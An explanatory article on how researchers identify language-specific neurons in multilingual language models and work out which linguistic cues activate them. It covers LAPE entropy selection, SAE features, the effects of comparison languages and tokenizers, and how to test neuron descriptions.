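# Which linguistic cues activate language-specific neurons in multilingual models

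## Language-specific neurons and the question of what activates them

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes and produces text in many languages using a single set of learned numbers. Among the hundreds of thousands of neurons in such a model, researchers have found some, called language-specific neurons, that fire often on text in one language and seldom on text in others. Researchers can find them largely by counting how often each neuron fires on each language, but these counts don't show what in the text makes a neuron fire, because Hindi text, for example, differs from English text in its letters, words, word endings, grammar and subject matter all at once. The property of the text that makes a neuron fire is the neuron's cue.

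### From text to firing neurons

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer, a program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts it into tokens, the pieces that the model treats as single units. A common English word is usually one token. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens, along with many words from languages that made up little of the text used to build its vocabulary.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final sum.

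The neurons sit in the feed-forward part. For the gated design that the Llama models use, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write the computation as

$$\mathbf{h} = \big(\mathrm{act}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\,W_1) \otimes \tilde{\mathbf{h}}\,W_3\big)\,W_2$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the vector at one position after attention, the three $W$ are matrices of learned weights, act is a fixed non-linear function and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Neuron $j$ is the $j$-th element of the vector inside the large brackets. Its value comes about in three steps. The model takes the dot product of $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ with column $j$ of $W_1$ and applies act, which gives the gate. It takes a second dot product, with column $j$ of $W_3$. The product of the two numbers is the neuron's activation, and the neuron then adds row $j$ of $W_2$, scaled by that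 activation, to the residual stream. Because attention has already mixed in the earlier tokens, the activation at a position can depend on everything up to that point in the text.

Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing on a token when its gate is above zero. The other factor in its activation can still be negative, so a firing neuron may push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions, and a count of open gates doesn't distinguish them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the two signs and give each its own automatically generated description. For one neuron in layer 22 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the positive side is described as "Hindi words with specific verb conjugations" and the negative side as the English word "are".

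Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is the usual reason for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the model as a much longer code, $\mathbf{f} = g(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})$, and then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from it. Training favours codes that rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ well with only a few entries above zero. Each entry is an SAE feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses SAEs to look for language-specific features and compares them with language-specific neurons. Arora and colleagues doubt that SAEs are needed, because in their tests on subject–verb agreement, circuits built from neurons were as small as circuits built from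 SAE features, and because an SAE always leaves part of the original vector unexplained. "Unit" here means a neuron or a feature where the difference does not matter.

### Where the idea came from

The current idea of language-specific neurons dates from 2024, when Tang and colleagues ran two openly available models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They recorded how often each neuron fired on each of up to seven languages, then kept the 1 percent whose firing was most concentrated in particular languages, as measured by an entropy score called LAPE. In the largest LLaMA-2, this was about 23,000 of roughly 2.29 million neurons. Setting one language's neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text, mainly in that language.

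In the same year, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, reported neurons that fire "uniquely for each language". They used 500 texts in each of six languages and ranked neurons by how well their activation distinguished one language from the other five. Any two languages shared fewer than 5 percent of the selected neurons. Both groups found the neurons mostly in the first and last layers, and both could change the language of a model's output by manipulating them.

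Neither group set out to identify cues. Tang and colleagues posited that language-specific regions of a model handle vocabulary, grammar and idiomatic expressions, but their experiments did not distinguish between these. Kojima and colleagues adapted a method designed for finding word-level concepts. They replaced a neuron's highest value in a text with its average over all tokens, to favour neurons that stay active throughout. The change suits their purpose, but averaging loses the information needed to identify a cue, which is which tokens made the neuron fire.

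In LLaMA-2, Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their language-specific neurons, and Tang and colleagues thought the likely reason was the characters that the two writing systems have in common. But in the smallest version of XGLM, a multilingual model that Kojima and colleagues examined, Chinese and Japanese shared only 27 of 2,000 neurons. French and Chinese shared 93, the most of any pair, which neither script nor language family explains.

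The same entropy score can label neurons "language-specific" even in a model that has had little chance to learn the language's grammar. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied it to ParsBERT, a model built for Persian alone, and found large numbers of "Japanese-specific" neurons. The paper attributes this to the difference in script, which is plausible, though unfamiliar tokens of any kind might have the same effect. English, French, German and Turkish had few such neurons or none. These four languages share the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that responds to Latin letters fires on all of them and doesn't count as specific to any one.

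### The candidate cues

Neuron descriptions from Arora and colleagues illustrate most of the candidate cues. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 54 prompts, asking for the opposites of six words in nine languages, and looked for neurons whose estimated contribution to the answer separated one language from the rest. The descriptions serve here only as examples of what a cue could be, because they are machine-written guesses and the neurons were not selected by how often they fire.

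- Script: the neuron fires on certain letters, whatever they spell. One neuron that separated the Spanish prompts has a description about tokens with specific accented characters.
- A single token, which may be a mere fragment without meaning. In Chinese a token can be one character, and one description mentions just that.
- Whole words, either function words or names. A neuron for German has the description "conjunctions like *und*".
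- Word endings. One description reads "names with specific endings like -berg", and oddly it belongs to a neuron that separated the Hindi prompts perfectly from all the others.
- Word order and grammar, such as a verb at the end of the clause or agreement between verb and object. An Arabic neuron's description speaks of "Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes".
- Accompaniments: anything that tends to come with the language without being part of it, such as topic, formality or the "read more" links of news sites. One description concerns Hindi prompts that ask for poetry.

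Even the descriptions mix the candidate cues. The Arabic one also mentions a religious or formal context, which accompanies the language but is not part of its grammar. On a larger scale, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selected both culture-specific and language-specific neurons, and found that on average 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were not also language neurons, which leaves 43.3 percent that were both.

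Consider now an ordinary sentence from a Hindi news site:

मुख्यमंत्री ने दिल्ली में नई योजनाएँ शुरू कीं।

*Mukhyamantrī ne Dillī mẽ naī yojnāẽ śurū kī̃.* "The chief minister launched new schemes in Delhi."

Every letter is in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and so is the vertical stroke that ends the sentence. The vowel sign ी occurs three times, so a neuron tied to it could fire three times if the tokenizer makes it a separate token. The function words *ne*, which marks the subject here, and *mẽ*, "in", are both very common, and the sentence also contains the name Delhi. *Yojnāẽ*, "schemes", has a feminine plural ending, and the verb form *kī̃* agrees with it. The verb comes last, and "in" follows the noun, whereas English puts it before. The topic is Indian politics, and a link reading और पढ़ें, "read more", may well come next on the web page.

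A neuron that responds to any of these cues will fire on this sentence and thousands like it, and will stay mostly silent on an English page. Its firing rate helps identify which cue it responds to less than one might expect. A neuron that fired only on *ne* would fire on too few Hindi tokens to meet the threshold of Tang and colleagues, who required firing on more than half of a language's tokens in the largest LLaMA-2. But attention carries information about *ne* to later positions, so a neuron that responds to that word can keep firing through the rest of the clause. A neuron that responds to a dozen function words can also reach a high rate.

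### What a neuron detects and what it promotes

A neuron's output need not concern the same thing as its input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) starts with a neuron without a gate. The neuron's input weights set one direction in the residual stream, and the neuron fires when the stream points that way. Its output weights set the direction it then adds to the stream. The added direction may be similar to the detected one, in which case the neuron strengthens what was already there, or it may be unrelated or roughly opposite. A neuron that detects Devanagari could therefore promote Hindi function words or suppress English ones.

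The direction a neuron detects may also represent something other than the token just read. In the early layers, the residual stream at *Dillī* mostly holds information about *Dillī*. In the late layers, it increasingly holds the model's prediction of the next token, and a neuron there can detect that prediction. Suppose a late neuron fires at *Dillī* because the model predicts that the postposition *mẽ* will follow. Someone who looks at the tokens on which the neuron fires will see Delhi, Mumbai and Lucknow and conclude that it detects place names, when it actually detects the predicted postposition.

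Arora and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic. One neuron in layer 28 contributes to the answer to an addition problem almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its automatic description refers to years in texts on US presidents and history, such as 2017 and 1797, with the firing marked on the digits before the final 7. This describes where the neuron fires fairly well but misses its function.

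The problem matters especially for language-specific neurons because many of them are in late layers. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that those in Llama 3.1 8B were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28 and little of the early cluster reported in the 2024 studies. When they read out the token the model would produce if it stopped at each layer, tokens of the right language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. Many language-specific neurons are therefore in the part of the network that prepares the next word. In Arora and colleagues' study, the neuron that contributed most to the Hindi answers is in the very last layer. Its description mentions Hindi conjunctions, but it is unclear from the description whether the neuron fires on a conjunction or just before one.

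Continuous Hindi text rarely shows whether a neuron detects Hindi input or responds to a coming Hindi token, because one Hindi token usually follows another. The two are easier to tell apart where the language changes. In an English sentence that begins "The Hindi word for water is", the last token read is English and the most likely next token is Hindi. At "is", a neuron that detects Hindi input should be inactive or nearly so, while one that responds to a coming Hindi token should fire.

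### What an answer would have to predict

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) take up the open question of what linguistic properties these units encode, and conclude that they encode surface form, above all script. However, they compare whole sets of units, and a set can be sensitive to script on average while some neurons in it respond to a particular word or ending. For a single neuron, the question is which property of the text up to a given token determines whether the neuron fires on that token.

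"It responds to Hindi" is no answer, since it only repeats the count by which the neuron was found. An answer has to say on which tokens of a new text the neuron will fire and on which it will not, and it earns credit mainly on texts in which the candidates come apart. Four such texts already give four cues different records:

| Text | Devanagari script | Hindi function words | Verb at the end | Indian politics |
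|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi political news in Latin letters | silent | fires only if spelling does not matter | fires | fires |
| A Nepali recipe in Devanagari | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Hindi political news with the words shuffled | fires | fires | mostly silent | fires |
| An English report on politics in Delhi | silent | silent | silent | fires |

Real neurons will be more complicated. One may activate only when two cues occur together, such as a Hindi function word written in Devanagari, and another may have different cues for its positive and negative activations. Any claim about what activates a neuron should therefore include how many of its activations on new text the proposed cues account for, and how often those cues appear without activating it.

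## Choosing neurons and comparison languages

To study what activates Hindi neurons, researchers must first decide which neurons count as Hindi neurons. Many studies use LAPE, an entropy score introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The selection depends on a few cut-offs and, more than one might expect, on which other languages are in the comparison.

### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues begin by running the model on text in each of $l$ languages. For every neuron and every language $k$ they compute the activation probability $p^k$, the share of the language's tokens on which the neuron fires. They divide each of a neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that the results add up to one, and take the entropy:

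$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} p^j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} q^k \ln q^k$$

The score is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, for a neuron that fires on only one language, to $\ln l$, for a neuron that fires equally often on all $l$ languages.

The division removes how often the neuron fires overall. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 2 percent of English tokens has the same entropy as one that fires on 0.6 percent and 0.02 percent. The second neuron fires so rarely that a handful of names could account for its score.

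Tang and colleagues therefore add a filter. They pool the activation probabilities of all neurons on all languages, find the 95th percentile, and keep only the neurons that exceed it on at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest version, this threshold is 0.515. How many neurons remain depends partly on the number of languages. With seven languages, each neuron contributes seven values to the pool. The top 5 percent of values could then come from as few as 5 percent of the neurons, if the same ones fire often on every language, or as many as 35 percent, if each fires often on only one.

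The final selection consists of the neurons with the lowest entropy, 1 percent of the model's total. Tang and colleagues describe the ranking before the filter, but they probably filter first, because filtering last would normally leave fewer than the full 1 percent they end up with. Gurgurov and colleagues, who use the same method, explicitly filter first.

A selected neuron counts as specific to every language for which its activation probability exceeds the threshold. In LLaMA-2 70B, the neuron counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron is specific to about one and a half languages.

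Tang and colleagues also tried simpler rules, and judged each by whether switching off one language's neurons harmed mainly that language. When they computed the entropy from average activation values instead of firing rates, other languages were harmed too. For example, switching off Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. A fixed requirement that a neuron fire on 95 percent of a language's tokens gave no clear pattern. These results are a good reason to prefer LAPE for finding neurons that matter to one language, but they don't show which cues activate those neurons, since neurons that respond to script and those that respond to grammar could both pass.

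### Selecting SAE features

The percentile filter doesn't work for SAE features, because nearly all of them are zero on any given token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B that have 131,072 features per layer and keep only the 32 largest activations on each token. The average feature is therefore active on at most 0.024 percent of tokens. The 95th percentile of activation probabilities is 0.07 percent, which is too low as a threshold to remove much.

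The SAE-LAPE method has two fixed requirements. For at least one language, a feature must be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples, which are short texts averaging about 40 tokens. A feature then counts as specific to each language for which its activation probability is at least half of its highest probability for any language. The method keeps only features specific to a single language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features meet all these conditions.

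SAE-LAPE also computes the entropy, but its selection rule, as the paper describes it, has no entropy cut-off. For example, a feature active on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 29 percent of tokens in each of the other 14 languages studied could count as Hindi-specific, because 29 is less than half of 60. Yet its entropy would be 2.68 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages, so LAPE would rank it among the least specific.

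The 98 percent requirement also removes features that respond to uncommon words, endings and constructions, and favours features that respond to something in nearly every sentence. The resulting list therefore isn't evidence that narrow cues are rare.

### Ranking neurons as classifiers

Kojima and colleagues treat each neuron as a classifier for one language instead of counting how often it fires. To score a neuron for French, they sort their 3,000 texts, 500 of them French, by the neuron's average activation.

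The score is the neuron's average precision. Roughly, one goes down the sorted list, calculates the share of French texts so far each time a French text appears, and averages these shares. The result is 1 if all the French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is unrelated to French, and about 0.09 if all the French texts come last.

Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose activation tends to be lower on French than on the other languages. LAPE misses neurons like the second group because their entropy is high. For example, a neuron that fires on 60 percent of the tokens in five languages but only 2 percent in a sixth has an entropy of 1.64 nats, close to the maximum of 1.79. Its cue may be something the sixth language lacks, and someone who reads only the texts that activate it most strongly will probably see none in that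 language.

The two lists differ in other ways. Kojima and colleagues select exactly 2,000 neurons for every language, so the length of a list carries no information, and the lowest-ranked neurons may recognise the language poorly. They also count about 1.36 million candidate neurons in the 7B version of LLaMA-2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger number matches the outputs of all the weight matrices in each layer, including those of attention, so some neurons on Kojima and colleagues' lists may lie outside the feed-forward hidden vector.

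### How the comparison languages change the result

Take an invented neuron that fires on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and on 2 percent each of English and Russian tokens. The three rates add up to 0.64, which gives normalised values of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The entropy is

$$-(0.9375 \ln 0.9375 + 2 \times 0.03125 \ln 0.03125) \approx 0.28 \text{ nats},$$

about a quarter of the maximum for three languages. A rate of 60 percent would also pass a filter at 0.515, so the neuron looks Hindi-specific.

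If we add Marathi, a language of western India that uses Devanagari like Hindi, and the neuron fires on 55 percent of its tokens, the normalised values become 0.504 for Hindi, 0.462 for Marathi and 0.017 each for English and Russian. The entropy rises to about 0.84 nats. Some of this rise is inevitable because a fourth language raises the maximum from 1.10 to 1.39 nats, but the entropy also rises from a quarter of the maximum to about 60 percent.

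The neuron itself has not changed, but it may now drop off the list or stay on it as a neuron for both Hindi and Marathi, depending on how the other neurons score. SAE-LAPE's rule would exclude a feature with these rates, since 55 is more than half of 60. In Kojima and colleagues' ranking, the Marathi texts would mix with the Hindi texts near the top, and the neuron's score for Hindi could fall from about 1 to little more than 0.5.

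The Marathi result does not identify the cue, however, because Marathi and Hindi share more than a script. Both are Indo-Aryan languages, with many related words and the verb usually at the end. To separate script from family, a comparison set needs languages that share the script but not the family, and languages that share the family but not the script. For a Hindi neuron the set might include these:

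| Language | Uses Devanagari | Indo-Aryan | What a high firing rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | yes | yes | script, related words or grammar |
| Bodo | yes | no | script |
| Urdu | no | yes | words or grammar, whatever the script |
| Tamil | no | no | something else in common, such as Indian topics or a final verb |

Bodo is a Tibeto-Burman language of north-eastern India. Urdu has nearly the same grammar as Hindi and much of the same everyday vocabulary, but uses a form of the Arabic script. Useful comparisons for an Arabic neuron are Persian, which uses a form of the Arabic script but belongs to a different language family, and Maltese, a related language written in Latin letters. Serbian is especially useful because its speakers write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the script can vary without changing the language.

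A low activation rate on a language like Bodo is harder to interpret than a high one. The model has probably seen little Bodo, and its tokenizer may split Bodo words into different tokens from those in Hindi words. A neuron that responds to common Devanagari tokens might therefore fail to activate on Bodo even though script is one of its cues.

When the comparison set contains many languages, LAPE can rank a neuron for three languages as slightly more specific than a neuron for one. In a set of 21 languages, a neuron that fires on 60 percent of Hindi tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each of the other 20 has an entropy of 1.87 nats. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish tokens and 2 percent of the tokens in each of the other 18 has an entropy of 1.85 nats. The Hindi neuron scores higher because its 20 small rates together contribute most of its entropy.

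Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on which languages are included. Each neuron's full set of activation probabilities is therefore more useful for studying cues than the label "Hindi-specific". Researchers can also measure activation rates on Marathi, Bodo or Urdu after selecting the neurons, which leaves the original list unchanged.

### The counts for 21 languages

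Gurgurov and colleagues ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with 500 MB of text in each of 21 languages. The text came from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of mostly web pages. They repeated the selection with cut-offs from 1 to 5 percent of the neurons, and the difference turns out to be important:

| Language | Script | Neurons at 1 percent | Neurons at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
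| Hindi | Devanagari | 781 | 3,199 |
| Maltese | Latin | 617 | 5,043 |
| Korean | Hangul | 556 | 1,484 |
| Danish | Latin | 431 | 3,344 |
| Swedish | Latin | 420 | 3,089 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 400 | 1,913 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 394 | 1,546 |
| English | Latin | 61 | 151 |

Gurgurov and colleagues emphasise that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons of their own. At 1 percent, the seven languages in non-Latin scripts average 706 neurons, against 367 for the fourteen in Latin script, although Maltese, which uses Latin script, has more than Arabic or Russian. At 5 percent, the averages are nearly equal, at 2,629 and 2,604, and Korean has the fewest neurons of any language except English.

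The comparison set may explain much of this. Each of the seven languages is the only one in its script, apart from the characters that Japanese shares with Chinese. A neuron that responds to Devanagari therefore fires only on Hindi and has very low entropy. A neuron that responds to a word common to Swedish, Danish and Norwegian fires on all three, so it tends to be selected only when the cut-off is looser. The high count for Hindi at 1 percent doesn't show whether the neurons respond to Devanagari or to Hindi words or grammar, because the set contains no other language in Devanagari and no other Indo-Aryan language.

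The overlaps are also hard to interpret. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons at the 1 percent cut-off. Gurgurov and colleagues report this as 76.3 and 74.7 percent of the two languages' neurons, but their own totals of 420 and 431 give 69 and 67 percent. The overlap is large either way, but almost any explanation could account for it, because the two languages have closely related grammars, nearly the same alphabet and thousands of similar words.

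Pairs such as Polish and Russian, or Maltese and Arabic, would be more informative because they share a family but not a script. Gurgurov and colleagues report minimal neuron overlap between languages in non-Latin scripts and languages in Latin script. If that holds for these pairs, it favours script over family as the explanation. But script alone can't explain why Germanic languages share more neurons with one another than with other Latin-script languages. Shared tokens could explain both results, since Swedish and Danish have many tokens in common, while Polish and Russian have few because their alphabets differ.

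English has by far the fewest neurons, as it also does in LLaMA-2 70B, with 836 against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model trained mostly on English needs few neurons reserved for it. A simpler reason may be that English names, titles and quotations appear in text of every language, so neurons that respond to English fire on text in all languages.

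The amount of training data doesn't predict the counts well either. In BLOOM, Indonesian made up 1.4 percent of the training data and has about 2,800 language-specific neurons by Tang and colleagues' count, while Chinese made up 18 percent and has about 650. Vietnamese made up 3 percent and has only about 550, so languages with little data don't consistently have more neurons. Script doesn't explain the difference between Indonesian and Vietnamese, since both use Latin letters.

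The location of language-specific neurons varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28, and Gurgurov and colleagues found similar concentrations in the other models they tested, Mistral Nemo and two versions of Aya Expanse. In LLaMA-2 70B, by contrast, the second of 80 layers has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each.

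Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in architecture or training data. Model age alone doesn't explain it, because Tang and colleagues found no language-specific neurons in the first four layers of BLOOM, which is older than LLaMA-2. The selection method may also matter, since Kojima and colleagues did find a cluster in the early layers of smaller BLOOM models.

### Corpus, tokenizer and the zero threshold

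LAPE compares corpora, which differ in more than language. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia, whose Hindi and French editions cover different subjects in different proportions. LAPE could therefore classify a neuron as Hindi-specific because it responds to Indian place names or to the standard layout of an article about a village.

Kojima and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling from two collections of translated sentences, FLORES-200 and PAWS-X, so that the topics are similar in all six languages. However, translations can carry over wording and word order from the original.

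SAE-LAPE's corpora also come from translated collections (FLORES+, PAWS-X and XNLI), but not every collection covers every language. The Hindi corpus comes from FLORES+ and XNLI, and the Korean corpus comes from FLORES+ and PAWS-X. XNLI includes transcribed speech, so a feature that responds to conversational style could appear more specific to some languages merely because some of their examples came from XNLI.

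Some of the resulting features seem to be about topics. The machine-written descriptions of two Korean features concern King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and the description of a Hindi feature concerns the word "Pakistan". These descriptions can't be complete, because each feature had to be active in at least 98 percent of the examples in its language to be selected, and far fewer Korean sentences than that mention King Sejong. The features probably respond to something much more common and happen to respond most strongly to these topics.

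A second corpus of a different kind is a useful check. If a neuron is on the Hindi list for both web pages and translated sentences, its cue is less likely to be a topic or a page layout.

The tokenizer affects a neuron's activation probability because LAPE calculates it over tokens, not words. Suppose a neuron fires only on the Hindi word *mẽ*, "in", and a sentence has ten words, one of which is *mẽ*. If every word is one token, the neuron fires on 10 percent of the tokens. If the tokenizer splits each of the other nine words into three pieces, the neuron fires on one token in 28, or 3.6 percent. Splitting would instead raise the activation probability of a neuron that responds to word fragments. Activation probabilities are therefore not quite comparable between a language whose words the tokenizer mostly keeps whole and one whose words it often splits.

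Devanagari letters take three bytes each in UTF-8, while most Latin letters take one, so 500 MB of Hindi contains far fewer letters than 500 MB of English. The Hindi sample is still large enough for reliable rates.

Verma and colleagues selected units again on romanized text. They argue that tokenization alone doesn't explain the differences they found between scripts, because the overlap stays low in the middle layers. This makes the tokenizer a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since later layers can carry forward a difference that began with the tokens.

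The definition of firing causes a further problem because it counts every gate value above zero the same, however small. For example, a neuron's gate might be slightly above zero on 60 percent of English tokens and far above zero on 90 percent of Hindi tokens. LAPE would rank this neuron as unspecific because the two rates are similar. Kojima and colleagues' ranking would probably find it, since its average is much higher on Hindi. Conversely, a neuron can be on the Hindi list because of many activations too weak to have much effect on the model. Recomputing the rates with a higher threshold, such as 10 percent of the neuron's largest activation, would expose both cases.

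Zero is a more natural boundary for SAE features. However, the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B keep only the 32 largest feature activations on each token and set the rest to zero, so a feature's firing rate depends partly on how strongly other features respond to the same text.

### Which neurons to read closely

A researcher could read examples for all 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but would need to sample from the 781 Hindi neurons. Starting with the lowest entropies is likely to mislead. When Hindi is the only language in the set written in Devanagari, the ranking favors neurons that respond to the script, so they may be more common at the top of the list than further down.

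A random sample gives a rough estimate for the whole list of neurons, which a few striking examples can't provide. If 18 of 60 randomly chosen Hindi neurons respond to script, the share among all 781 is probably between 19 and 41 percent.

Since most neurons on the list are in late layers, a purely random sample may include very few early ones. Sampling separately from early, middle and late layers and weighting the results by the number of neurons in each group is better. The sample should also cover a range of activation probabilities, because a neuron that fires on nearly every Hindi token may well respond to a different cue from one that barely passes the filter.

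The sample also needs control neurons, which come from the same layers and fire about as often on Hindi but were not selected because they fire on other languages too. Whoever reads the examples should not know which neurons are controls. If the description "Hindi verb endings" seems to fit the controls as often as the Hindi neurons, it probably reflects what is common in Hindi text and has little to do with what makes a neuron language-specific.

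The texts for close reading should come from outside the corpus used to select the neurons. Some neurons are selected partly because of peculiarities of that corpus, such as a template that appears on thousands of pages, and reading more of the same pages would make the template look like a linguistic cue.

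## Reading the texts that activate a neuron and describing them

Once a neuron has been identified as specific to a language, the most direct way to investigate which cue activates it is to read the tokens on which it fires and look for what they have in common. A linguist or a language model reads them and writes a description, such as "Hindi postpositions". The description is a guess until someone tests whether it predicts the neuron's activation on new text.

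### Collecting and marking passages

The first step is to run the model over fresh text in several languages and record the neuron's activation at every token, keeping positive and negative values separate. Reading the passages with the highest values, perhaps twenty with no more than one per document, gives a first idea of the cue.

A second set of passages should come from lower activations. One can divide the range between zero and the neuron's highest activation into bands and draw the same number of passages from each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* similarly displays its features in ten equal activation bands. Weak activations matter because LAPE counts them the same as strong ones. If the strongest band contains only postpositions and the weakest contains every kind of Hindi word, "postpositions" describes what activates the neuron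 most but doesn't explain why LAPE classified it as a Hindi neuron.

The third set consists of near misses, texts that resemble the activating passages but leave the neuron silent. It is often easier to write these than to find them. Suppose every strong passage shows the neuron firing on ने, *ne*, which marked the subject in the sentence about the chief minister. The neuron might respond to the marker, to these letters wherever they occur, or to any postposition. Four short texts help to separate the possibilities:

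| Text | Subject marker | The letters ने | Any postposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| राम ने, *Rām ne*, "Ram" as subject | fires | fires | fires |
| उसने, *usne*, "he" or "she" as subject | fires | fires | fires |
| देखने, *dekhne*, "to see" | silent | fires | silent |
| राम को, *Rām ko*, "to Ram" | silent | silent | fires |

*Dekhne* and *usne* both end in the letters of the subject marker *ne*, but only *usne* contains the marker, which Hindi attaches to pronouns. In *dekhne*, the letters are part of the infinitive. A reader who doesn't know Hindi would probably group the two words together. The tokenizer also needs checking. If it keeps देखने as a single token, a neuron that responds to the separate token ने won't activate on it, whether or not the neuron distinguishes the marker from the infinitive ending.

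Each passage then needs to show the neuron's activation on every token and include all the preceding text. Many displays show only a few words around the token with the highest activation, but the cue may be much earlier. Deleting the earlier text and running the passage through the model again shows whether the neuron depended on it. For neurons in late layers, noting the token that follows each activation also helps, since the neuron may be responding to the model's prediction of that token.

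### Testing a description on new text

A description such as "fires on *ne*, *ko* and *mẽ* after a noun" is specific enough that a test could prove it wrong, whereas "related to Hindi grammar" is too vague to test.

To test the description, a researcher can take 1,000 tokens of new Hindi text at random and ask someone who hasn't seen the activations to mark where the neuron should fire. Suppose the neuron fires on 200 tokens, and the person marks 150, 120 of them correctly. The description's precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, is 120/150, or 80 percent. Its recall, the share of the neuron's activations that it predicts, is 120/200, or 60 percent. The next step is to read the 80 activations it missed.

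The text has to be a random sample because precision depends heavily on how often the neuron fires. In this example, the description matches 60 percent of the tokens that activate the neuron and 3.75 percent of the others. If half the tokens in a test set activated the neuron, these rates would give a precision of 94 percent. If only 1 percent did, the precision would be 14 percent.

### What the strongest passages leave out

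The passages that activate a neuron most strongly may not be in the language for which it was selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes a Turkish-specific feature in layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B that also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages, and a Japanese-specific feature in layer 8 that is strongly active on Bulgarian morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. This can happen because features are selected by how often they are active, while passages are ranked by how strongly they activate the feature. A feature could be weakly active on most Turkish tokens and strongly active on a few Spanish verb endings. According to the paper, its descriptions may be biased towards such examples. Ranking the passages separately within each language would reveal both patterns.

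Reading only the texts with the highest positive activations also misses those that make the activation negative. Arora and colleagues themselves read the passages for several neurons they had selected for their role in subject–verb agreement. One neuron in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects such as "they" and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of its positive activations mentions only *podem*, Portuguese for "they can", and the description of its negative activations refers vaguely to "direct references to objects or concepts".

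For a neuron in layer 17, the human readers found plural nouns in several languages, while the automatic description was "words indicating qualities or categories". The human descriptions are clearly more useful, but the readers knew that the neurons came from a task about singular and plural, which may have made them quicker to see grammatical number as the cue.

Their notes also show why the reader must know the languages. They list *jakyj*, "which", among Russian words, although it is Ukrainian. They translate Dutch *zijn* as "is", but it means "are" or "to be", and can also mean "his". These slips do little harm in a study of English agreement. But if a neuron is supposed to be specific to Russian, a Ukrainian word among its examples is evidence against the label, and a reader who can't recognise the word will miss it.

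### How a language model writes and scores descriptions

Reading fifty passages for each of several hundred neurons takes a long time, so researchers often use language models for this work. One model receives passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a description. A second model receives only the description and new text, and predicts where the neuron fires. A program compares these predictions with the recorded activations.

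In one method, called simulation, the second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The description can be scored by the correlation between predicted and recorded activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Arora and colleagues use descriptions from an earlier project, which had a simulator trained for this purpose. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the researchers kept the one from which the simulator best predicted the neuron's activations. Picking the best of 20 favours candidates that happened to do well on the scoring passages, so the chosen description needs to be scored again on other text.

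*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses two simpler methods. In detection scoring, the second model reads whole sentences and decides whether the feature is active in each. In fuzzing scoring, it sees a sentence with some words highlighted and judges only those words. Random guessing would be right half the time with either method. Median accuracy was 75 percent for detection and 76 percent for fuzzing, within the 70 to 80 percent range that the methods' developers had reported for other models.

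The average precision was 85 percent and the average recall 64 percent. At these rates, if the feature were active in 50 of 100 sentences, the second model would find 32 of those 50 and wrongly pick about 6 of the others. The paper attributes the low recall to the fact that the first model writes its descriptions mainly from the strongest examples, while the test also includes weak ones.

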